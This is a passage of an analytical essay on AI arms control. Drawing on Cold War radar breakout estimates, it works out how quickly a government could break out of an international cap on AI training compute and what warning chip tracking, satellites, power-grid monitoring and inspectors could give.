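The odds are a different matter, because the agencies did make a prediction about what would happen. Yet an event with a 10 percent chance fails to occur nine times out of ten, and one with a 30 percent chance fails to occur seven times out of ten. Suppose that someone in 1982 thought 10 percent and 30 percent were equally likely to be the right figure. After a decade without a breakout, the odds in favor of the lower figure would be:

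**0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 to 1**

That person should now be about 56 percent confident in the lower figure, barely more than before. If the choice had been between 10 percent and 90 percent, the same outcome would have favored the lower figure by nine to one. A decade without a breakout is therefore strong evidence against the claim that one was nearly certain, but very weak evidence against the agencies' estimates.

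A longer record of forecasts would be a fairer test. If analysts give ten unrelated events a 20 percent chance each, about two should happen. If none did, that would be a reason to suspect that the analysts were too pessimistic, since accurate estimates would produce that result only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). The repeated breakout estimates of the 1980s can't serve as such a record because they all concerned the same decision by largely the same leaders.

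The evidence of intentions in the Soviet documents is more useful. In the summer of 1985, relations with the United States were poor, SDI was under way, and the defense industry was getting much of what it asked for. Even then, Soviet leaders approved research and left deployment for later. This suggests that 30 percent was too high and that the Army's figure of 10 percent or less was closer. But ministries worked on wider defenses throughout the decade, and the leaders doubted they could hold the ministries back, so the agencies had some reason to plan for a breakout even though one was unlikely.

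## How long would a breakout from international limits on AI take?

A breakout from a cap on AI training could take about four months if a government used chips it already had, and about a year and a half if it had to build a large data center first. At the recent pace of progress, better algorithms could also produce the capability the cap is meant to prevent in two or three years, without anyone exceeding the cap. These estimates are worked examples for limits that do not exist yet, and changing some of the assumptions could change them severalfold.

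### What people propose to limit

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how much computation developers may use to train an AI system or how capable the system may be. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September, but they did not set a limit. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. In December, Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, was still asking what the limits would be, how to measure them and who would monitor compliance.

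AI developers use specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that perform about a quadrillion simple operations per second. They install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working model. Its main stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Later stages are called post-training and often use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks, and the software adjusts it to favor whatever scored well. The size of a run is its total number of operations, so a run of 10^26 operations is a hundred times as large as one of 10^24.

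The main proposals limit different parts of this process.

- **Caps on training computation.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would be legal but monitored.
- **Registration of chips.** Under Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and developers could train models only in audited data centers.
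- **A halt above a capability level.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Plan A also includes a pause, at the level of top human experts.

A capability limit is closest to what people worry about, but capability is hard to measure. Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a good research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had nearly the same loss but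 scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them as equal.

The examples below use a computation cap because it is the easiest limit to calculate with. They assume a cap of 10^24 operations, as in the draft treaty, and a forbidden capability that takes 10^26 operations with current methods. The second number is a guess, at about the scale of recent leading models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A more dangerous system might need much more computation.

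### Building a new data center

A government would need a new data center if inspectors were watching all its existing ones. Construction would then determine how long a breakout took, as it did for the Soviet radars, but it would be much faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites two figures from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data center, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months for construction. The fastest completed build of any leading AI facility took about four months.

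An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw between one and two kilowatts, so a gigawatt site could hold at least 500,000 of them. Suppose that the government already has the chips or can buy them:

- Planning, site preparation and orders: 3 months
- Construction: 12 months
- Training run on 500,000 chips: less than 1 week
- Post-training and testing: 2 months
- Lead time: about 17 months

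The estimated lead time depends most on construction time. If the builders matched the record of four months, the lead time would fall to about nine months. A tenfold increase in the computation needed would add only about six weeks.

Twelve months is also a planned duration, and projects often finish late. The Pechora radar took about twice as long as the Soviet government had planned. Data centers resemble one another much more than the first radars of a new type did, so there is less reason to expect a delay on that scale, but delayed power connections or faulty equipment could still add months.

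The builders might not need such a large site. With 50,000 chips, about a tenth as many, the same run would take around six weeks. Finke notes that construction could be faster if a smaller data center were enough to exceed the limit.

The supply of chips is the other uncertainty. If registration worked and nobody would sell to the government, it would have to divert chips from elsewhere or make its own, which could take much longer than constructing the building. This is a good reason to register chips as well as watch construction sites.

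Finke uses the build times to choose a notice period for leaving an agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a place to put them. He recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction takes, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead. The ABM Treaty's notice period was six months, but large radars took about 18 times as long to build.

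### Using chips that are already installed

A government that already has a large data center can skip construction. The same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, so the lead time depends mostly on software and on the length of the run:

**length of run = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per chip per week)**

According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. That rate is close to the chip's theoretical maximum at the usual 16-bit precision, and real training runs seldom get near it. The table assumes half that speed.

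| Operations needed | 25,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9 days | 2 days | 11 hours |
| 10^26 | 90 days | 22 days | 4 or 5 days |
| 10^27 | about 2.5 years | 7 months | 45 days |

Suppose the government diverts 100,000 chips, spends a month preparing the data and software, trains for 22 days, and then needs two months for post-training and testing. The lead time is a little under four months. With 25,000 chips, it is about six months.

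This answer depends most on how much computation the forbidden capability needs, because that is the least certain input. If it needed 10^27 operations, the lead time with 100,000 chips would rise to more than ten months. If 10^25 were enough, the training run would take two days, and almost all the remaining time would go into preparation and post-training.

A developer could do much of that work in advance. It could lawfully collect data, write the training software and test it on small runs. It might also have a powerful model from before the agreement. The draft treaty's separate cap on post-training is meant to cover such models, since more reinforcement learning could make them considerably more capable without another pretraining run. A developer starting from one of them might need only the two months of post-training, or less.

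A run just above a low cap would need very little equipment. At the speed assumed in the table, 400 chips could perform 10^24 operations in eight weeks. A company could house them in an ordinary server room.

Companies could also break limits on how they use their chips without installing new chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from research on new capabilities to customers and safety work, with independent auditors checking. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research before the limit. Returning to that share would more than quadruple the computing power it uses for this research.

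It may even be unclear when a company has started to break such a rule. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works if companies relabel their research to avoid the limit. They would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, which makes relabeling harder but also restricts some harmless work.

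### Reaching the capability below the cap

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from less computation. A computation cap does not stop this. If the forbidden capability takes 10^26 operations today and methods become ten times as efficient, it takes 10^25. Once the requirement falls to 10^24, developers can reach the capability legally:

**years needed = log(operations needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(annual efficiency gain)**

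In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 2.6 years. Epoch AI describes the general method, in which researchers compare the capabilities of leading models with the computation used to train them, then use statistics to separate the effect of more computation from that of better software.

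Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

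Progress could also be faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. McCandlish expects it to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. The last row of the table is a guess at the effect of such a speedup.

| Annual efficiency gain | Cap of 10^25 operations | Cap of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

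The length of a breakout depends most on the annual gain. Under the stricter cap, it varies from a year and a half to more than seven years depending on that gain.

The sixfold rate might not continue under a low cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Estimates based on the largest models could therefore exaggerate the gains available below a cap. Researchers would also be unable to test their ideas on large runs.

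Patel and Han's estimate has the opposite problem. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's cap, and their estimate leaves out secret methods and reinforcement learning. The true rate under a cap is probably between 1.9-fold and sixfold, unless AI systems take over much of the research.

The news about Claude's training made this problem more pressing. A forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Plan A would make algorithmic research public on the theory that monitors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to use it. If leading models need fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. A commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as hoped.

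Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still take around 10^26. That is a good reason not to read too much into the figure for "most" Claude models, but even by his estimates, the requirement fell by two-thirds in about a year.

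McCandlish thinks a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended using a threshold of 10^25 to decide which developers to regulate. Crossing that threshold would lead to regulation, not a ban, but a treaty's cap would go out of date in the same way.

Reaching the capability while staying below the cap might not count as a breakout, because nobody would have to leave the agreement, violate it or even decide to evade it. But the agreement would still have failed at its purpose, and if the research were public, many countries could reach the capability at about the same time.

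### A pause can shorten the lead time

The clearest attempt to model an AI breakout is Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan considers two countries that have paused at their current capability, one six months behind the other, and asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than six months because the follower had been getting about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause and that their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could therefore catch up in 5.74 months, even though neither country has made progress in the meantime.

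Other countries would also have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens almost 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. At twice the cost, it would not be worth starting.

Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real countries. Several come from the AI Futures Project's own judgments, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that chips keep accumulating. A treaty that limited the number of new chips would slow the effect. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, because a halt on capability alone lets the parties build up the means of breaking it.

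### Where the radar comparison holds

The comparison with radars works best for a government that would need a new gigawatt data center to break out. Like a large radar, the data center takes longer to build than the rest of the program and is difficult to hide. If a cap were high enough that only such sites could exceed it, the other parties could watch for their construction. They would have about a year of warning, compared with nine or ten years for the radars.

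Construction time is a much less reliable source of warning when the AI chips are already in place. American officials worried that the Soviets would legally finish the slowest part of a nationwide defense by completing their border radars. A country with large commercial data centers would have finished the slowest part before an AI agreement began. It would also have less work left to do. The Soviets still needed interceptor sites across the country, while an AI developer needs only one successful training run and can then copy the model to any other data center with suitable chips.

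Copying also makes a breakout harder to reverse. Demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar restored at least as much warning time as it would take to put its buildings up again. Inspectors could also watch workers demolish a data center, but because a trained model fits on a few disks, they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model or the training software.

A fixed threshold could also become outdated faster for AI training than it did for radars. The 1972 threshold for large radars depended on their power and antenna area. A radar at that threshold was not much more dangerous in 1988 than in 1972, although better computers could extract more from its signals. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations will achieve in two years what takes 36 times as many operations today.

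The parties could keep lowering the cap to compensate, and the draft treaty would allow its monitoring body to adjust the thresholds. But to offset two years of such progress, the cap would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 operations. By the draft's estimate of chip speed, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in under three weeks. Radars were useful for warning because they had to be enormous, but violating a strict cap would take less and less hardware as the cap fell.

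### Objections to treating AI as arms control

Some supporters of an agreement to limit AI compare it to arms control. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. Fauchet cites nuclear weapons as evidence that countries can restrain a dangerous technology.

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that arms control has succeeded only between equals, while Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The ABM Treaty is a partial counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union had comparable offensive forces in 1972, but the United States was ahead in missile-defense technology, and Soviet leaders seem to have signed partly for that reason. A country that is behind may welcome a limit, but it is harder to explain why the country that is ahead would accept one.

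Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification cannot settle who keeps the technological lead, who gets access to research or who sets the thresholds. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which he thinks Washington would reject. If the United States kept a decisive advantage instead, Beijing might see the deal as "technologically enforced containment."

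These objections are about whether countries would sign, but the terms of the bargain would also affect how quickly a country could break out. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it has less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, it would need 4.4 months. The concessions that might bring China into an agreement could therefore leave the United States with much less time to respond if China broke it.

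## What warning could monitors of an AI agreement expect?

Monitors could expect about a year of warning if a government had to build a very large data center before it could break out. They could expect two or three months if the government used chips already running in a declared data center, provided that monitoring equipment now under development works. Satellites and power meters could not detect better algorithms, so monitors would have to follow the research itself.

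### What monitors could see, and when

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which governments and companies would declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they did with them. Monitors would then check that the declared work followed the rules and that nobody was doing undeclared work, either on declared chips or elsewhere. A violator would probably look for the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that that check works.

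| Source of warning | When a sign would appear | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | When chips leave the factory or change hands | New chips going to unknown buyers | Older chips with poor records; declared chips put to a new use |
| Satellite images | During construction | Large new sites | Small sites; a new use for an existing building |
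| Electricity records | Once the chips are running | Unexplained round-the-clock loads | Chips among much larger loads or off the grid |
| Equipment and inspectors in data centers | Perhaps days into a training run | Forbidden work on declared chips | Undeclared sites |
| Reports from computing providers | When a customer orders or uses many chips | Companies that rent chips | Providers that break the rules themselves |
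| Whistleblowers and interviews | At any stage, including planning | Any route that needs many people | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | At any stage | Potentially any route | Well-guarded projects |

The lead times worked out earlier for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations give some idea of how much warning would remain.

| Route | First sign that monitors recognize | Warning time |
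|---|---|---|
| New gigawatt data center, 17 months | Start of construction | About 14 months |
| New gigawatt data center, 17 months | Start of the training run | About 2 months |
| 100,000 installed chips, just under 4 months | Start of the training run | Under 3 months |
| 100,000 installed chips, just under 4 months | End of the training run | About 2 months |
| Better algorithms below the cap | None from chips, buildings or power | None |

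Monitors would get the 14 months only if they could tell early that a building site was part of a breakout. Companies routinely build large data centers, and a forbidden one would look much like the rest. The ABM Treaty restricted where early-warning radars could be built. An AI agreement could similarly ban any large undeclared data center, so that monitors would not need to know what its owners planned to run there.

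### Chips and buildings

Production records would give the earliest warning. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal for tracking chips and checking what developers had trained with them.

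Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers using public information could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect monitors could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Sales records also don't always show the final user. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese firms may have bought export-controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and that it is unclear how many.

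Supporters of Plan A are more optimistic. According to *Introducing Plan A*, investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a median estimate that such a project could have computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, ignoring the chance that it is discovered. At the speeds used earlier, that many chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than two days. The decade is therefore the estimated time to reach a far more advanced capability, and is little help in judging how quickly a hidden project could exceed a training cap.

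Satellites would find large sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when land is cleared, roofs are added and construction ends, and it recognizes AI data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from a single test of image-classification software, which found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller ones.

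Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing a high training cap than a low one, because a site with 10,000 chips would take more than seven months to perform 10^26 operations but only about three weeks to perform 10^25.

Images also reveal little about what happens inside a building. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledged that even a perfect analysis of a building might not show who was using it or how much.

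A violator would not necessarily be less likely to be caught by building in an unusual location. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that a data center on the seabed would be hard to detect once it was running, but that building and servicing it would require specialized shipyards and vessels that monitors could watch. They consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

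### Finding small sites through the power grid

A violator could also split a training run among many small sites connected by the internet. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a limit on memory, because each site has to hold a copy of the model. MIRI estimates this would nearly double the cost of a secret run at the scale of leading models and require five times as many sites.

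Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how many inspections it would take to find such a network in the United States. A site with 16 H100s and its cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts continuously, as much as 20 homes use. That load would stand out on its own meter, but Parshall counted about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites that already use enough electricity to mask it.

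A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 small sites working for two years. If inspectors visited the possible locations at random, they would need about 2,650 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site before the run ended. If the violator mixed small clusters with much larger power users in the way worst for inspectors, the number would rise to about 6,750. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

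The average warning would be fairly long. With 2,650 visits a year, spread evenly, inspectors would have about a 90% chance of finding a site at least six months before the run ended, about a 75% chance at least a year before, and about a 50% chance at least 18 months before.

These times would be shorter for a violator with more chips. With four times as many sites, the run would take six months. Inspectors would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding a site before the run ended, because there would be four times as many sites to find, each running for a quarter as long. But the typical warning would fall from about 18 months to four and a half.

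Smaller runs would be harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, so the number of visits required would rise to about 24,000 a year. By the same method, enforcing the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations would take about 90,000 visits a year, because there might be only two sites to find. However, a run that small may not produce anything dangerous with current methods.

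Parshall assumes that every visit to the right site finds the chips, that the chips use power from the grid, and that the inspectors can trust the measurements. The last assumption is reasonable for a government looking for violations by companies on its own territory, but much less so for foreign monitors investigating a government that controls the power company. Electrical monitoring has a good domestic record. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro used similar methods to find illegal cannabis farms that each used about as much power as a 16-chip site, and it reduced electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

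### Inside declared data centers

To catch a government breaking the agreement with chips it had declared, monitors would need to know what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The researchers expect that each method could eventually provide a separate check, but that violators could get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. Existing security features are probably hackable. The best interception devices would require changes to the hardware around the chips. Precise measurements might require millions of sensors, and researchers cannot yet use such measurements to work out exactly what a chip computed.

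*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think monitoring data centers is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better algorithms or distributed training methods could make monitoring much harder.

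Simple measurements could give the earliest warning. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that the rhythm of a data center's power use can distinguish training from serving customers. That would be useful during a complete halt to training. Under a cap, monitors would also need to tell a legal training run from an illegal one, and power use alone is too crude for that.

Other methods would mainly provide evidence after the fact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable entering or leaving a data center to record a short code calculated from the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched the code. This would make it hard to lie about past activity, but an auditor who came once a month could easily arrive after a 22-day run had finished.

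Companies that rent out chips might notice a violation sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring them to report suspicious customers, so that a failure to report would be evidence that the company was involved. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States because others had proposed that data center operators enforce rules on AI developers. Operators could help catch a customer who violates an agreement, but they are a poor source of warning about violations by their own government.

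### People who might talk

Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could start them at short notice. They could also reveal a breakout during planning, before a satellite or power meter had anything to detect. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

The chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on how many people are involved. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 95 percent. With ten, it is just under 10 percent. A government could choose a small, trusted group, and a small group could more easily do the work if AI systems did more of the engineering.

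Estimates of how many people a hidden network would need also vary widely. MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Parshall's calculation for 10^26 operations needs as few as 131 sites, which one or two technicians could maintain, though electricians and building staff might also notice something. MIRI's confidence that somebody would talk is based on the larger network, so it does not apply to the smaller one.

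Intelligence agencies might learn of a project without the other government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI spreads disinformation and noise. But nobody has published a detection probability for whistleblowers or spies that is comparable to Parshall's for inspections.

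### From a warning to a response

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. After discovering the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States waited more than six years for the Soviet Union to promise to dismantle it. A forbidden training run on 100,000 already installed chips would take only 22 days.

Suppose monitors detect the run on its first day. They give the government two weeks to explain, spend four weeks inspecting and allow leaders four weeks to decide what to do. These steps take 70 days, less than the warning time of about 82 days. But the main training run ends on day 22, about a week into the inspection. The government could then copy the model to another site and finish it there, so shutting down the original data center would no longer stop the breakout.

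The agreement would therefore need some response that monitors could use before they were sure. Baker and colleagues list several steps for ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive monitoring, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. The order could matter, because pausing a suspicious cluster before investigating it would keep a guilty operator from finishing the run while the two governments argued. An innocent operator would lose a few weeks of computing time.

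Pausing works only at a site that monitors can reach or whose operator cooperates. Otherwise, governments could only impose sanctions or export controls, resume their own AI development, or launch cyber or military attacks. Sanctions would probably take effect too late to stop a three-week run. An attack could be quick enough but might start a war. Baker and colleagues hope that the threat of such responses would be enough to deter violations.

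Researchers have paid much less attention to who would make these decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what would trigger a response. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent forbidden development, but governments could easily disagree about what was reasonable. The United States and China could each demand inspections, and either could also be the government under suspicion.

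Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what counts as proof. For example, they could presume a violation if a government refuses an inspection, as in nuclear nonproliferation. Negotiators would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. According to War on the Rocks, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear test inspections, they based the numbers they proposed on political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, not on calculations by technical experts. The two sides failed to agree, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

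Parshall gives a formula for the political choice. A rational violator breaks the rules only if:

**chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

To deter a violator, the chance of detection must be at least 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty, and at least 99 percent if the gain is 99 times the penalty. A government that thinks advanced AI would give it a decisive advantage might accept a very high risk of being caught.

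Monitors might also lose access before a breakout begins. Finke considers START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START required six months' notice of withdrawal, but Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START. If a government stopped AI inspections in the same way, a six-month notice period would offer little protection against a breakout that took less than four months.

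### Ways to get more warning

Limiting the number of installed chips is the most direct way to lengthen the warning, but the limit would have to be severe. Cutting the 100,000 chips in the example to 50,000 would add only about three weeks to the breakout. Cutting them to 10,000 would lengthen it from under four months to more than ten, but would prevent most of the data center's legitimate work. MIRI's draft would also require governments to switch off chips that monitors could not check adequately and to verify that they stayed off.

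Supporters of an agreement disagree about whether fewer chips would make it safer. Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would create "dry tinder," a large stock of legal computing power that a government could redirect if the agreement collapsed. One reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* is that secret projects can benefit from better algorithms developed elsewhere, but not from other people's chips. On this view, allowing more chips and restricting algorithms keeps secret projects small compared with legal ones. A large legal stock makes an open breakout faster and a secret one less rewarding, so the best policy depends on which kind of breakout is more likely.

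Continuous monitoring would shorten the detection delay without taking chips away from customers. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Secrecy is a harder objection than cost, because monitors inside a data center could steal models or learn about military work. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could also concentrate power. They propose equipment that would report only whether the work followed the rules, but it would have to be secure enough for both sides to trust it.

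Neither measure would do much about better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including finding secret projects and monitoring high-risk organizations. Such limits could slow the fall in the computing power needed for a dangerous model, but monitors would have to watch researchers as well as machines, which would intrude more on privacy. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability forever. They think monitoring could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defenses.

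### Lessons for estimators

Any estimate of how long an AI breakout would take should include the number of chips, the operations needed, the annual gain in efficiency and the assumed start date. Without these figures, the estimate could become misleading even faster than the unchanging completion dates of the mid-1980s did. If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, a 22-day training run would take only about four days.

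Estimators should also assess separately whether a government could train a forbidden model, whether it would choose to, and how much the model would help it. In public statements about Soviet missile defense, American officials often treated the first two as one question. With AI, the third answer may be the least certain, because a model could exceed a computing cap without giving its owner an important advantage.

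Dissents are worth keeping because they can change the result by years, as the 1982 dispute over the existing Soviet radars did. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many AI Futures Project team members had different intuitions about secret projects. A median estimate would be more useful if it included those views and explained which assumptions led to the disagreement.

Finally, estimators should help officials compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed breakout. In the simplest case, a response is worthwhile if:

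**chance of a breakout > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing a breakout)**

If missing a breakout would be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, officials should respond when the chance of a breakout is above 5 percent. The threshold is different for each response. Asking for an explanation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence is enough. A military strike would require much stronger evidence, because attacking an innocent country could be catastrophic.

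False alarms could be common even with a good test. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In one dataset Parshall used, which covered somewhat larger buildings, 6 of 796 used power as steadily as a hidden cluster would be expected to. If the same proportion held nationally, about 7,000 innocent buildings would look suspicious. The estimate from a second, more representative dataset is only about 14. Inspectors could visit 7,000 buildings, but a government that treated each one as proof of a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

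The false alarm over the Soviet Tallinn system helped start a large American buildup in the 1960s. A mistaken accusation of an AI breakout could do similar damage if the accuser responded by restarting the training runs that the agreement had stopped.
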